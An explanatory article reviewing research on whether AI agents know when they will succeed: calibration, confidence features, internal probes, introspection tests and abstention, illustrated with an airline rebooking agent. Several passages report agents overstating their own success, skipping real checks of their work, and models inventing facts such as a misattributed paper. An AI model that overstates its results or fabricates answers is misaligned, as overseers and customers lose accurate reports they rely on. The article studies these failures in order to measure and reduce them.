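Favouritism can't be the main cause, because both models overestimated each other's patches as well as their own. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average estimate of 74 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent, but part of that gap may be deserved, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini. Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91 per cent against 72. The tendency of chat models to trust their own replies can't be the main cause either, because the reviewers received the patches as proposals to assess, not as their own earlier replies.

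A simpler reason is that the reviewers could only read the patches, whereas an engineer who wants to know whether a patch works will usually run it. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) compared asking agents to check their work with giving them a way to check it. Their agents worked on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images, with time limits of 5 to 20 minutes.

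Asking agents to check their work had almost no effect. They compared it with known answers in 19 per cent of runs when the prompt didn't ask for a check, and in 22 per cent when it told them not to submit without convincing evidence. In about three quarters of runs, agents checked only that the answer was in the right format. Wiedmann and colleagues then added a tool that scored the agent's current answer against the true one. The share of runs with a real check roughly tripled, and one model's average overestimate of its own score almost disappeared. No business has the true answers to build such a tool, but many could offer a weaker check. For example, an airline's agent could reload a booking after changing it and compare the dates with the request.

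### Trusting a weaker tool

Wiedmann and colleagues asked agents to predict their own scores, and the predictions were too high on average. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had an average error close to zero, though large overestimates and underestimates that cancel out could also produce that average. Agents with a full recipe for the task overestimated much less than those that had to work out the method themselves.

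Each agent could use specialist models, which are programs trained for one scientific field. On three of the four tasks, the specialist was far better than the agent's own language model. On the fourth, a set of 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy, the language model alone got 96.7 per cent right and the specialist, AstroSage, got 67.1 per cent.

Agents used AstroSage in 99.8 per cent of runs and scored 68.5 per cent on average, far less than they would have scored by answering the questions themselves. On questions from US medical licensing exams, agents also used a weaker medical model in every run. The best valid run scored 49 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for the language model alone.

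The agents' instructions probably contributed, since they mentioned tasks that need "domain expertise you might not already have". In many runs, the prompt also named the specialist or explained how to use it. But agents chose AstroSage almost as often when the prompt didn't mention it. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that agents may assume a specialist is better, or may never test their own answers. Even the scoring tool raised one model's accuracy only from 71 to 73 per cent and another's from 68 to 72, so agents that could see they were getting over a quarter of the questions wrong still rarely tried answering without AstroSage.

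An agent can choose well between its own answer and a tool's only if it has a rough estimate of how often each is right. An agent that always uses the tool's answer can be badly overconfident about the result even if it has little confidence in its own knowledge.

### Reading confidence from the record of a run

Zhang and colleagues don't ask the agent for its opinion. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens throughout a finished run. It summarises them in 48 numbers, or features, of four kinds:

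- 19 describe how confidence changes, such as its largest jump and its largest drop between steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are within steps and across the run.
- 5 describe the run's shape, such as the number of steps and the tokens per step.

A simple formula turns the features *x* into a probability of success:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

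The weights *w* set how much each feature counts, and *b* is a constant. If the weighted sum comes to 0, the confidence is 50 per cent, and if it comes to −2, about 12 per cent. Training chooses the weights that best fit a few hundred past runs whose outcomes are known. One version also reduces the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Zhang and colleagues kept the formula simple because labelled runs are expensive, and larger neural networks gave erratic results with so few runs.

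The table compares AUROC for three ways of scoring the same runs. The agents could search the web and write programs.

| Questions | Stated percentage | Token probabilities in the last step | Holistic Trajectory Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Calibration sometimes improved much more. On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration error fell from 0.66 for stated percentages to 0.03. AUROC hardly improved there, so most of that gain must have come from learning that the agent usually fails.

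The method carries over to some new tasks. A calibrator trained only on SimpleQA ranked runs on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, as well as one trained on HotpotQA itself. A calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, also ranked runs on Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam, but the probabilities it assigned were far off, with a calibration error of 0.50 instead of 0.03.

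Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven sets of questions and tested it on GAIA, the set of web and file tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used. Its calibration error was 0.12, lower than the 0.14 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. But it was worse at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.69, and its Brier score of 0.245 was barely better than the 0.25 from predicting 50 per cent every time.

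*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) separately tested the method on interactive coding tasks with three small open models and found AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.80. The method beat a plain average of token probabilities in all nine comparisons. A probe of the model's hidden states at each action did better than the method in eight of the nine. Customers of closed models often can't use either approach.

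### Foresight, difficulty and depth

The calibrator scored an AUROC of 0.84 when Zhang and colleagues pooled runs from all seven question sets, higher than on any single set. Pooling makes the task easier, because a calibrator can do well just by giving lower scores to runs from harder sets. This doesn't help distinguish a good attempt at a question from a bad one.

Hathidara designed measurements to separate these abilities, and used them on agents trained to predict their own success. After each action, the agent states a confidence *c* that the whole task will succeed. When the attempt ends, every step in it earns

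reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This is the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues used for single answers, applied here to an outcome that may be dozens of steps away. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on simulated household chores, with six attempts at each chore and four variants of the reward.

A step's confidence can be higher in successful attempts for three reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the step's position in the run may itself predict the outcome. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so most late steps belong to failures. A score that only counts the steps taken so far has an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the 0.74 for the untrained agent's confidence.

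Hathidara therefore looked at the first three steps, where counting is useless, and also restricted which steps to compare.

| Comparison | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
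| Attempts at the same task, at the same step | 0.63 | 0.61–0.69 |

Training made the agent better at recognising early which chores it would fail, but did not clearly improve its ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same chore. The evidence on the second point is limited because the comparison only works for chores with both successful and failed attempts, and the untrained agent had both on only 20 of the 128 chores.

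On text adventure games, training produced a statistically significant gain between attempts at the same task, but only from 0.48 to 0.51 over the first three steps, which is still chance. An agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format reached 0.52.

Calibration error on the chores fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning to expect failure. Its average confidence dropped from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent, while its success rate stayed at about 20 per cent.

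### Choosing which runs to check

On some tasks, the confidence an agent states at the end of a run can be a good guide to whether it has failed. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard research questions with a search engine and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was 0.85 at the end of the run, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60 on average.

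The reason seems to be that the agents keep changing direction. On one set of questions, they did so at least once in 87 per cent of runs. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over the first four searches, but those figures were based on an approach it later abandoned. Its confidence jumped to 85 per cent when it combined the clues and found a candidate.

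Kaddour and colleagues found almost no sign that agents could tell, at the end of a coding task, whether they had failed, so the kind of task probably matters. An agent looking for a headmaster who fits a set of clues can check the right one against them once it finds him, but a reviewer who can't run a patch has little to check it against.

Suppose the airline's agent finishes 1,000 rebookings, 300 of them wrong, and the staff have time to check 300. If they choose at random, they will find about 90 of the wrong ones. If they check the 300 with the lowest confidence and the AUROC is 0.85, they will find about 200. With an AUROC of 0.58, like GPT's after reading its patches, they will find about 110. (These figures assume that the scores of right and wrong bookings follow bell curves of equal width.)

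The list depends only on the order of the scores, so it is useful even if the agent never reports less than 80 per cent confidence. The staff should also check a random sample of the other 700 bookings to estimate how many errors remain among them. Otherwise they will never see the agent's most confident mistakes.

Training an agent doesn't necessarily make its confidence more useful for choosing which tasks to attempt. If Hathidara's untrained agent attempted only the half of the chores on which it was most confident early on, its success rate would rise from 20 to 36 per cent. After training, the equivalent rate was 35 to 36 per cent, so the untrained agent's stated confidence was just as useful for choosing between chores, even though it was far too high.

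For research questions, Li and colleagues recommend restarting the agent when its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than interrupting the agent partway. A rebooking agent can't always start again, because its first attempt may have cancelled a flight. The airline could instead have the agent prepare changes without making them, rank them by confidence, and let staff review those with low confidence before any are submitted to the booking system.

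## Is it self-awareness?

A passenger asks the airline's agent about the bereavement refund that doesn't exist, and the agent declines to name a deadline. Somebody who calls this self-awareness could mean any of three things:

- The agent declines when it should and answers when it should (good timing).
- It does so by using information about its own state, such as whether it has the rule in memory (self-monitoring).
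- It has that information in a way that an outside observer does not (privileged access).

Good timing is the easiest to test because the test only needs a mix of answerable and unanswerable queries. But an agent could pass by declining every query that contains the word "bereavement", as long as none of those queries had an answer. It would then have good timing on that test without any information about itself.

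Researchers have to change something inside the model while keeping the question the same, and see whether the model then declines more or less often, to show self-monitoring. Showing privileged access requires comparing the model with an observer that has the same question and the same record of the model's past successes and failures.

None of the three implies consciousness, and the name of the SelfAware dataset refers only to knowing when to answer. A model may even make a true statement about itself without monitoring itself. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model just because its developers trained it to.

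### A default that familiar names switch off

Some of the clearest internal evidence comes from 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. Researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and these ones seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the default and let the model reply "basketball".

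The researchers then changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. Weakening them for Jordan sometimes led to replies that suggested uncertainty. But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The pathway is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

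It can also misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though the model lacked the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model eventually declined. An airline's agent might make the same mistake if it recognizes the phrase "bereavement fare" but hasn't learned the deadline.

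*Do I Know This Entity?* reports similar experiments. Strengthening a model's internal signals for unknown names made it decline questions about people it knew, while strengthening those for known names made it invent facts about people it didn't. The paper's conference version describes such signals as "self-knowledge". They meet the test for self-monitoring in a modest sense, because changing them changes whether the model declines. But they track whether the model recognises a name, which is a rough guide to whether it knows a particular fact.

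*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that boosting a model's internal confidence signal made it abstain less, and suppressing the signal made it abstain more. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect on abstention as the other factors the study considered as explanations.

A model can monitor itself and still answer when it should abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measured an internal margin between answering and abstaining just before the model replied. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The margin was generally lower for unanswerable inputs, so it contained information about answerability. But on average, it still favoured answering for 27 per cent of unanswerable inputs, ranging from 11 per cent for a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to 41 per cent for a Gemma model with 4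 billion.

### What a linear probe can and can't prove

Most internal evidence comes from linear probes instead of interventions. A linear probe multiplies each number in a model's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

Here *x* is the hidden state, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Researchers choose the weights that best separate labelled examples, such as facts the model can reproduce and facts it can't. If the probe also separates new examples, the hidden state contains information that distinguishes the two groups.

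A probe's success doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe finds. An outsider can tell from a shop's electricity meter whether the shop is open, but the staff don't read the meter to decide when to open. The probe's success also doesn't prove that the information is about the model, because the probe may have picked up how obscure the fact is, or just the wording of the question.

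Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on the model's hidden state just before it produced facts about footballers, films, cities and songs. They counted a fact as "known" if more of the right answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most probable than in the least probable 30 per cent of its vocabulary, and as "forgotten" if the reverse was true. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of a baseline that ignores the hidden state.

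| Model | Probe accuracy | Baseline accuracy | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 82.0% | 50.9% | 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 79.4% | 67.4% | 0.85 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 83.1% | 80.3% | 0.84 |
| Pythia 70M | 82.2% | 82.2% | 0.55 |

The smallest Pythia model has about the same probe accuracy as Gemma, but only because about 82 per cent of its facts have the same label. The probe did no better than giving every fact that label.

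The Gemma result is more interesting because it goes beyond familiarity with names. For 1,865 of the 3,669 people, places and works in the dataset, the model recalled some facts and failed to recall others. Claude 3.5 Haiku needed a signal for individual facts to avoid making up the Karpathy paper.

However, the definition of "known" is very generous. A fact can count as known even if the right answer is only the model's 400th choice, when the model would normally say something else. The two groups are also easier to separate because the facts between them were left out. And Tamoyan and colleagues didn't test whether another model's hidden state would have worked as well, so calling this "self-awareness" goes further than their evidence.

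Probes for unanswerable questions may also work only on the kind of question used to train them. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on six open models. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing information had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on another such set. Probes for passages that don't contain the answer carried over about as well, at 0.77 to 0.90. But probes trained on SelfAware's questions, many of which nobody can answer, scored only 0.46 to 0.57, about chance, on one of the maths sets.

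Kamiński and colleagues leave open whether models represent these kinds of unanswerable question separately, because SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions differ in wording. After they removed the part of the hidden state that the words could predict, the probes' AUROC on the maths set rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

The researchers also tried conversations in which a user reveals a task's requirements one message at a time. They tested whether probes trained on single questions could detect when the model had enough information to start. In three of the four models, these probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the layers where they normally worked best. They usually classified the request as complete one or two messages too early. Probes trained on the conversations reached about 0.93, but so did a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages.

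When Kamiński and colleagues used the retrained probes to trigger clarifying questions, 74 to 88 per cent of the triggers came when information was missing, compared with 54 to 58 per cent for random triggers. But the models didn't reliably complete more tasks than they did without the probes. The main difficulty was how the models used the user's clarifications.

### Could another model tell just as well?

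All of this could be explained without self-awareness. A model may have learned which questions are hard in general. For example, any model is likely to get a village councillor's birthday wrong, and a model can learn to predict that without any information about itself.

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found evidence on both sides. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly, using its hidden state after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. They also trained outside predictors that used a separate model's numerical summary of the question's text. On new trivia questions, an outside predictor did slightly better than the probes, so the prediction could be made from the question's text without the model's hidden state.

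The probes did better on unfamiliar subjects. They beat the best alternative by 0.10 to 0.22 in AUROC on people's birth years and by 0.05 to 0.18 on which country a city is in. Models that replied "I don't know" without being told this was allowed tended to do so when the probe's score was low. These results are the best reply to the deflationary explanation, but they have limits. Neither method worked on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The outside predictors also used a summary of the text rather than another chat model's hidden state, which might contain just as much information about which facts are obscure.

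A better test is whether a model predicts itself more accurately than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made this test prominent in *Looking Inward*. They asked models about their own hypothetical replies, such as what the second character would be or whether the number would be even. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour.

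Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour. Llama predicted its own replies about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally stronger. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with more training, its predictions changed too. But models couldn't predict properties of longer replies, such as stories, and the training didn't help with related tasks. The researchers suggest that a model might work out its reply internally and then report a property of it. If so, the model has privileged access to its own replies, but this isn't obviously the same as knowing what it doesn't know.

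*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objected to this kind of comparison because two models trained on different data may differ in ways that make each better at predicting itself, even if neither can introspect. In a comparison described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than those of other models.

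Another negative result concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged their own temperature, while other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models judged themselves no better than the other models did, because they relied on the style of the sentence, which any reader could see.

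By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its other answers than an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length before answering, also showed the advantage.

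### Predicting right and wrong answers

To decide whether to abstain, a model mainly needs to predict whether its answer will be right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 per cent. But Llama gets 78.3 per cent of these questions right, so predicting success every time would have worked about as well. The similar scores are weak evidence against privileged access, since both models may have learned little.

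When the models could also see Llama's answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging which were correct, probably because Qwen answers more of the questions correctly itself. Xiao and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past successes and failures of eight models. It predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a version trained on Llama's record alone. Training on other models' records therefore improved its predictions about Llama, as the deflationary explanation would suggest.

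Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, noticed that such comparisons can hide privileged access. The two models they compared were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions. If one model could tell perfectly which questions it would get right, and assumed the other would get the same ones right, it would correctly predict the other's success or failure about 80 per cent of the time without any information about the other's state.

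Researchers trained probes on the hidden states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full sets of questions, a model's own hidden state was generally no better than another model's at predicting whether it would answer correctly. They then tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Here, a model's own hidden state had an advantage of about 5 per cent on factual questions, which appeared in all nine comparisons, but no advantage on maths questions.

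Choosing these questions puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because any information in its hidden state about its own success is now misleading. The model's advantage is still evidence that hidden states contain something specific to each model, since probes that relied only on general difficulty should have done equally well. But it overstates how much a business would gain from using the model's own hidden state, since the gain on ordinary factual questions was close to zero.

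The advantage also grew in the later layers of the network, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model recalls a fact or fails to. Maths may be different because success there depends more on how hard the problem is than on which facts the model learned.

Privileged access may not be enough for introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model would also need to represent something about its own states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network got too large could be very accurate without representing anything about the network's states.

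Earlier experiments found that models could sometimes detect when researchers altered their internal activity. Singh and colleagues added cases in which only the prompt pushed the model towards an unusual state. Four open models often reported tampering in these cases too, even when told about the difference between the two. They may therefore have detected that something was odd without identifying the cause. An agent that declined questions because they seemed odd might still be useful, but it would also decline unusual questions it could answer.

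### Knowledge boundaries and refusals

Some tests put these abilities under the heading of awareness without comparing the model with an outsider. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, tested 18 models on 15 abilities, one of which is recognising the boundary of their knowledge. A model answers 453 hard questions, and in a separate conversation replies "yes" or "no" when asked whether it can answer each one. Its score is

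(right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all questions

The published random baseline for this score is 20.2 per cent. That seems far too low, since choosing "yes" or "no" by coin toss would score 50 per cent on average, whatever the model's accuracy. A model that got 20 per cent of the questions right and always replied "no" would score 80 per cent. A model can therefore beat the published baseline without any knowledge of its limits, and the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

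Li and colleagues also compared the models with 36 people. On self-awareness as a whole, even the lowest-scoring group of people scored 50.6 per cent above the median model. The gap doesn't measure how much better people are at recognising what they don't know, because the category also covers abilities such as recognising one's own writing, for which the researchers gave people a fixed score of 100 per cent. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also older.

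*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own safety refusals. Four models read 300 requests, ranging from safe to clearly harmful, and predicted whether they would refuse each one. They then received the same requests in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behaviour correctly 95.7 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0 per cent, GPT-5.2 88.9 per cent and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0 per cent. The same method would work for abstentions, which are distinct from safety refusals.

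An outsider could probably predict the models' refusals nearly as well as the models did. Gondil had sorted the requests into five levels of harm, with 100 requests at the middle level and 50 at each of the others. The models refused 0.3 per cent of requests at the middle level and 57 per cent at the next. Suppose they refused none at the two lowest levels and all at the highest. A rule that predicted refusal only for the top two levels would then be right about 93 per cent of the time. That would make it more accurate than two of the four models, without any information about their internal states.

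The less predictable requests are a better test. On requests that Sonnet 4.5 usually but not always refused or accepted, its accuracy fell to between 78 and 79 per cent. GPT-5.2's fell to between 66 and 69 per cent. Even these results can't establish privileged access without another model's predictions for the same requests.

### Does reliability depend on self-awareness?

Abstention counts as part of reliability as long as it happens at the right times. A passenger who gets "I don't know" instead of an invented deadline is better off whether the agent checked its own memory, recognised a hard question or had its answer blocked by a second model. At a 5 per cent error rate, Xiao and colleagues' small outside judge allowed 30 per cent more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence did. The judge was trained for this task and Llama's confidence was not, so the comparison doesn't test whether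 a model has privileged access to what it knows. A business that combines an agent with an outside judge can count the two as one reliable system.

Models tend to lack the same facts, so a second model may be good at predicting whether the first can answer a question, even when the second can't answer it.

Self-monitoring matters more when the queries change. Suppose the airline introduces a real bereavement refund and gives its agent the new rule. An agent that declines every query containing "bereavement" will keep declining, even though its record on old queries was perfect. If the agent instead declines only when it lacks the rule, it should start answering.

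An outside judge trained on past queries may have the same weakness as the word rule. Xiao and colleagues found that their judge carried over well to new models but less well to new sets of questions, although recalibrating it with 5 per cent of the new data largely fixed its confidence scores. The probes that Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia carried over to other factual subjects, which suggests that a model's internal state can be useful when there are no past results to learn from. But those probes failed on maths word problems, and the probes of Kamiński and colleagues failed in conversations, so methods that use internal information don't always carry over either.

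Privileged access would matter most on facts that the agent has learned and an outside judge hasn't, because the judge may then underestimate the agent's chance of being right. It could also matter in a long task, if the agent's internal state contained signs of trouble that its actions didn't show. So far, agents' forecasts of their own success on coding tasks have been little better than chance, so the forecasts give users little of any such information.

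An airline can test for the practical problem without deciding what to call it. It could leave all questions about one subject, such as its new loyalty scheme, out of the data used to train a judge or set a threshold. It could then check how often the agent gives wrong answers about that subject, and how often it declines questions it could have answered.
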